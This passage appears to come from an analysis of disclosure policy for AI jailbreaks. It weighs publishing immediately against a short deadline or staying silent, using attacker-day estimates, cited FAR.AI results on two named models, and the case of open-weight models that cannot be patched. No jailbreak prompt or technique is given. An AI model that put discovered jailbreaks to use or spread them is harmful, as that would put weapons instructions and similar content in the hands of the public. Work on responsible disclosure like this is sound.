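When a jailbreak is easy to rediscover, setting a short deadline is likely to be better than publishing immediately. Waiting 14 days adds 7 attacker-days if the developer does nothing and saves 22 if the developer acts, so it is worthwhile if the finder thinks the chance of a response is at least about one in four. When a jailbreak is hard to rediscover, publishing it does more harm than staying silent, even if the developer never responds. FAR.AI's results suggest that Grok 4.5 is closer to the first case and Fable 5 to the second, so one disclosure rule may not suit both.

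The model assigns the same harm to a day when one skilled group has a jailbreak as to a day when everyone has it, which favours publication. In the example with r at 0.8, secrecy becomes the better choice if private attackers do less than about 38% as much harm per day as the public would. That seems quite possible for a jailbreak that gives weapons instructions, because publication could reach many people who would never have found it themselves.

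A fix to an open-weight model doesn't reach the copies people already have, so a published jailbreak keeps working on them for all 365 days. By this measure, publishing it can never be better than keeping it secret. Someone who publishes such a jailbreak needs another justification, such as persuading the developer to test the next model properly before releasing it.
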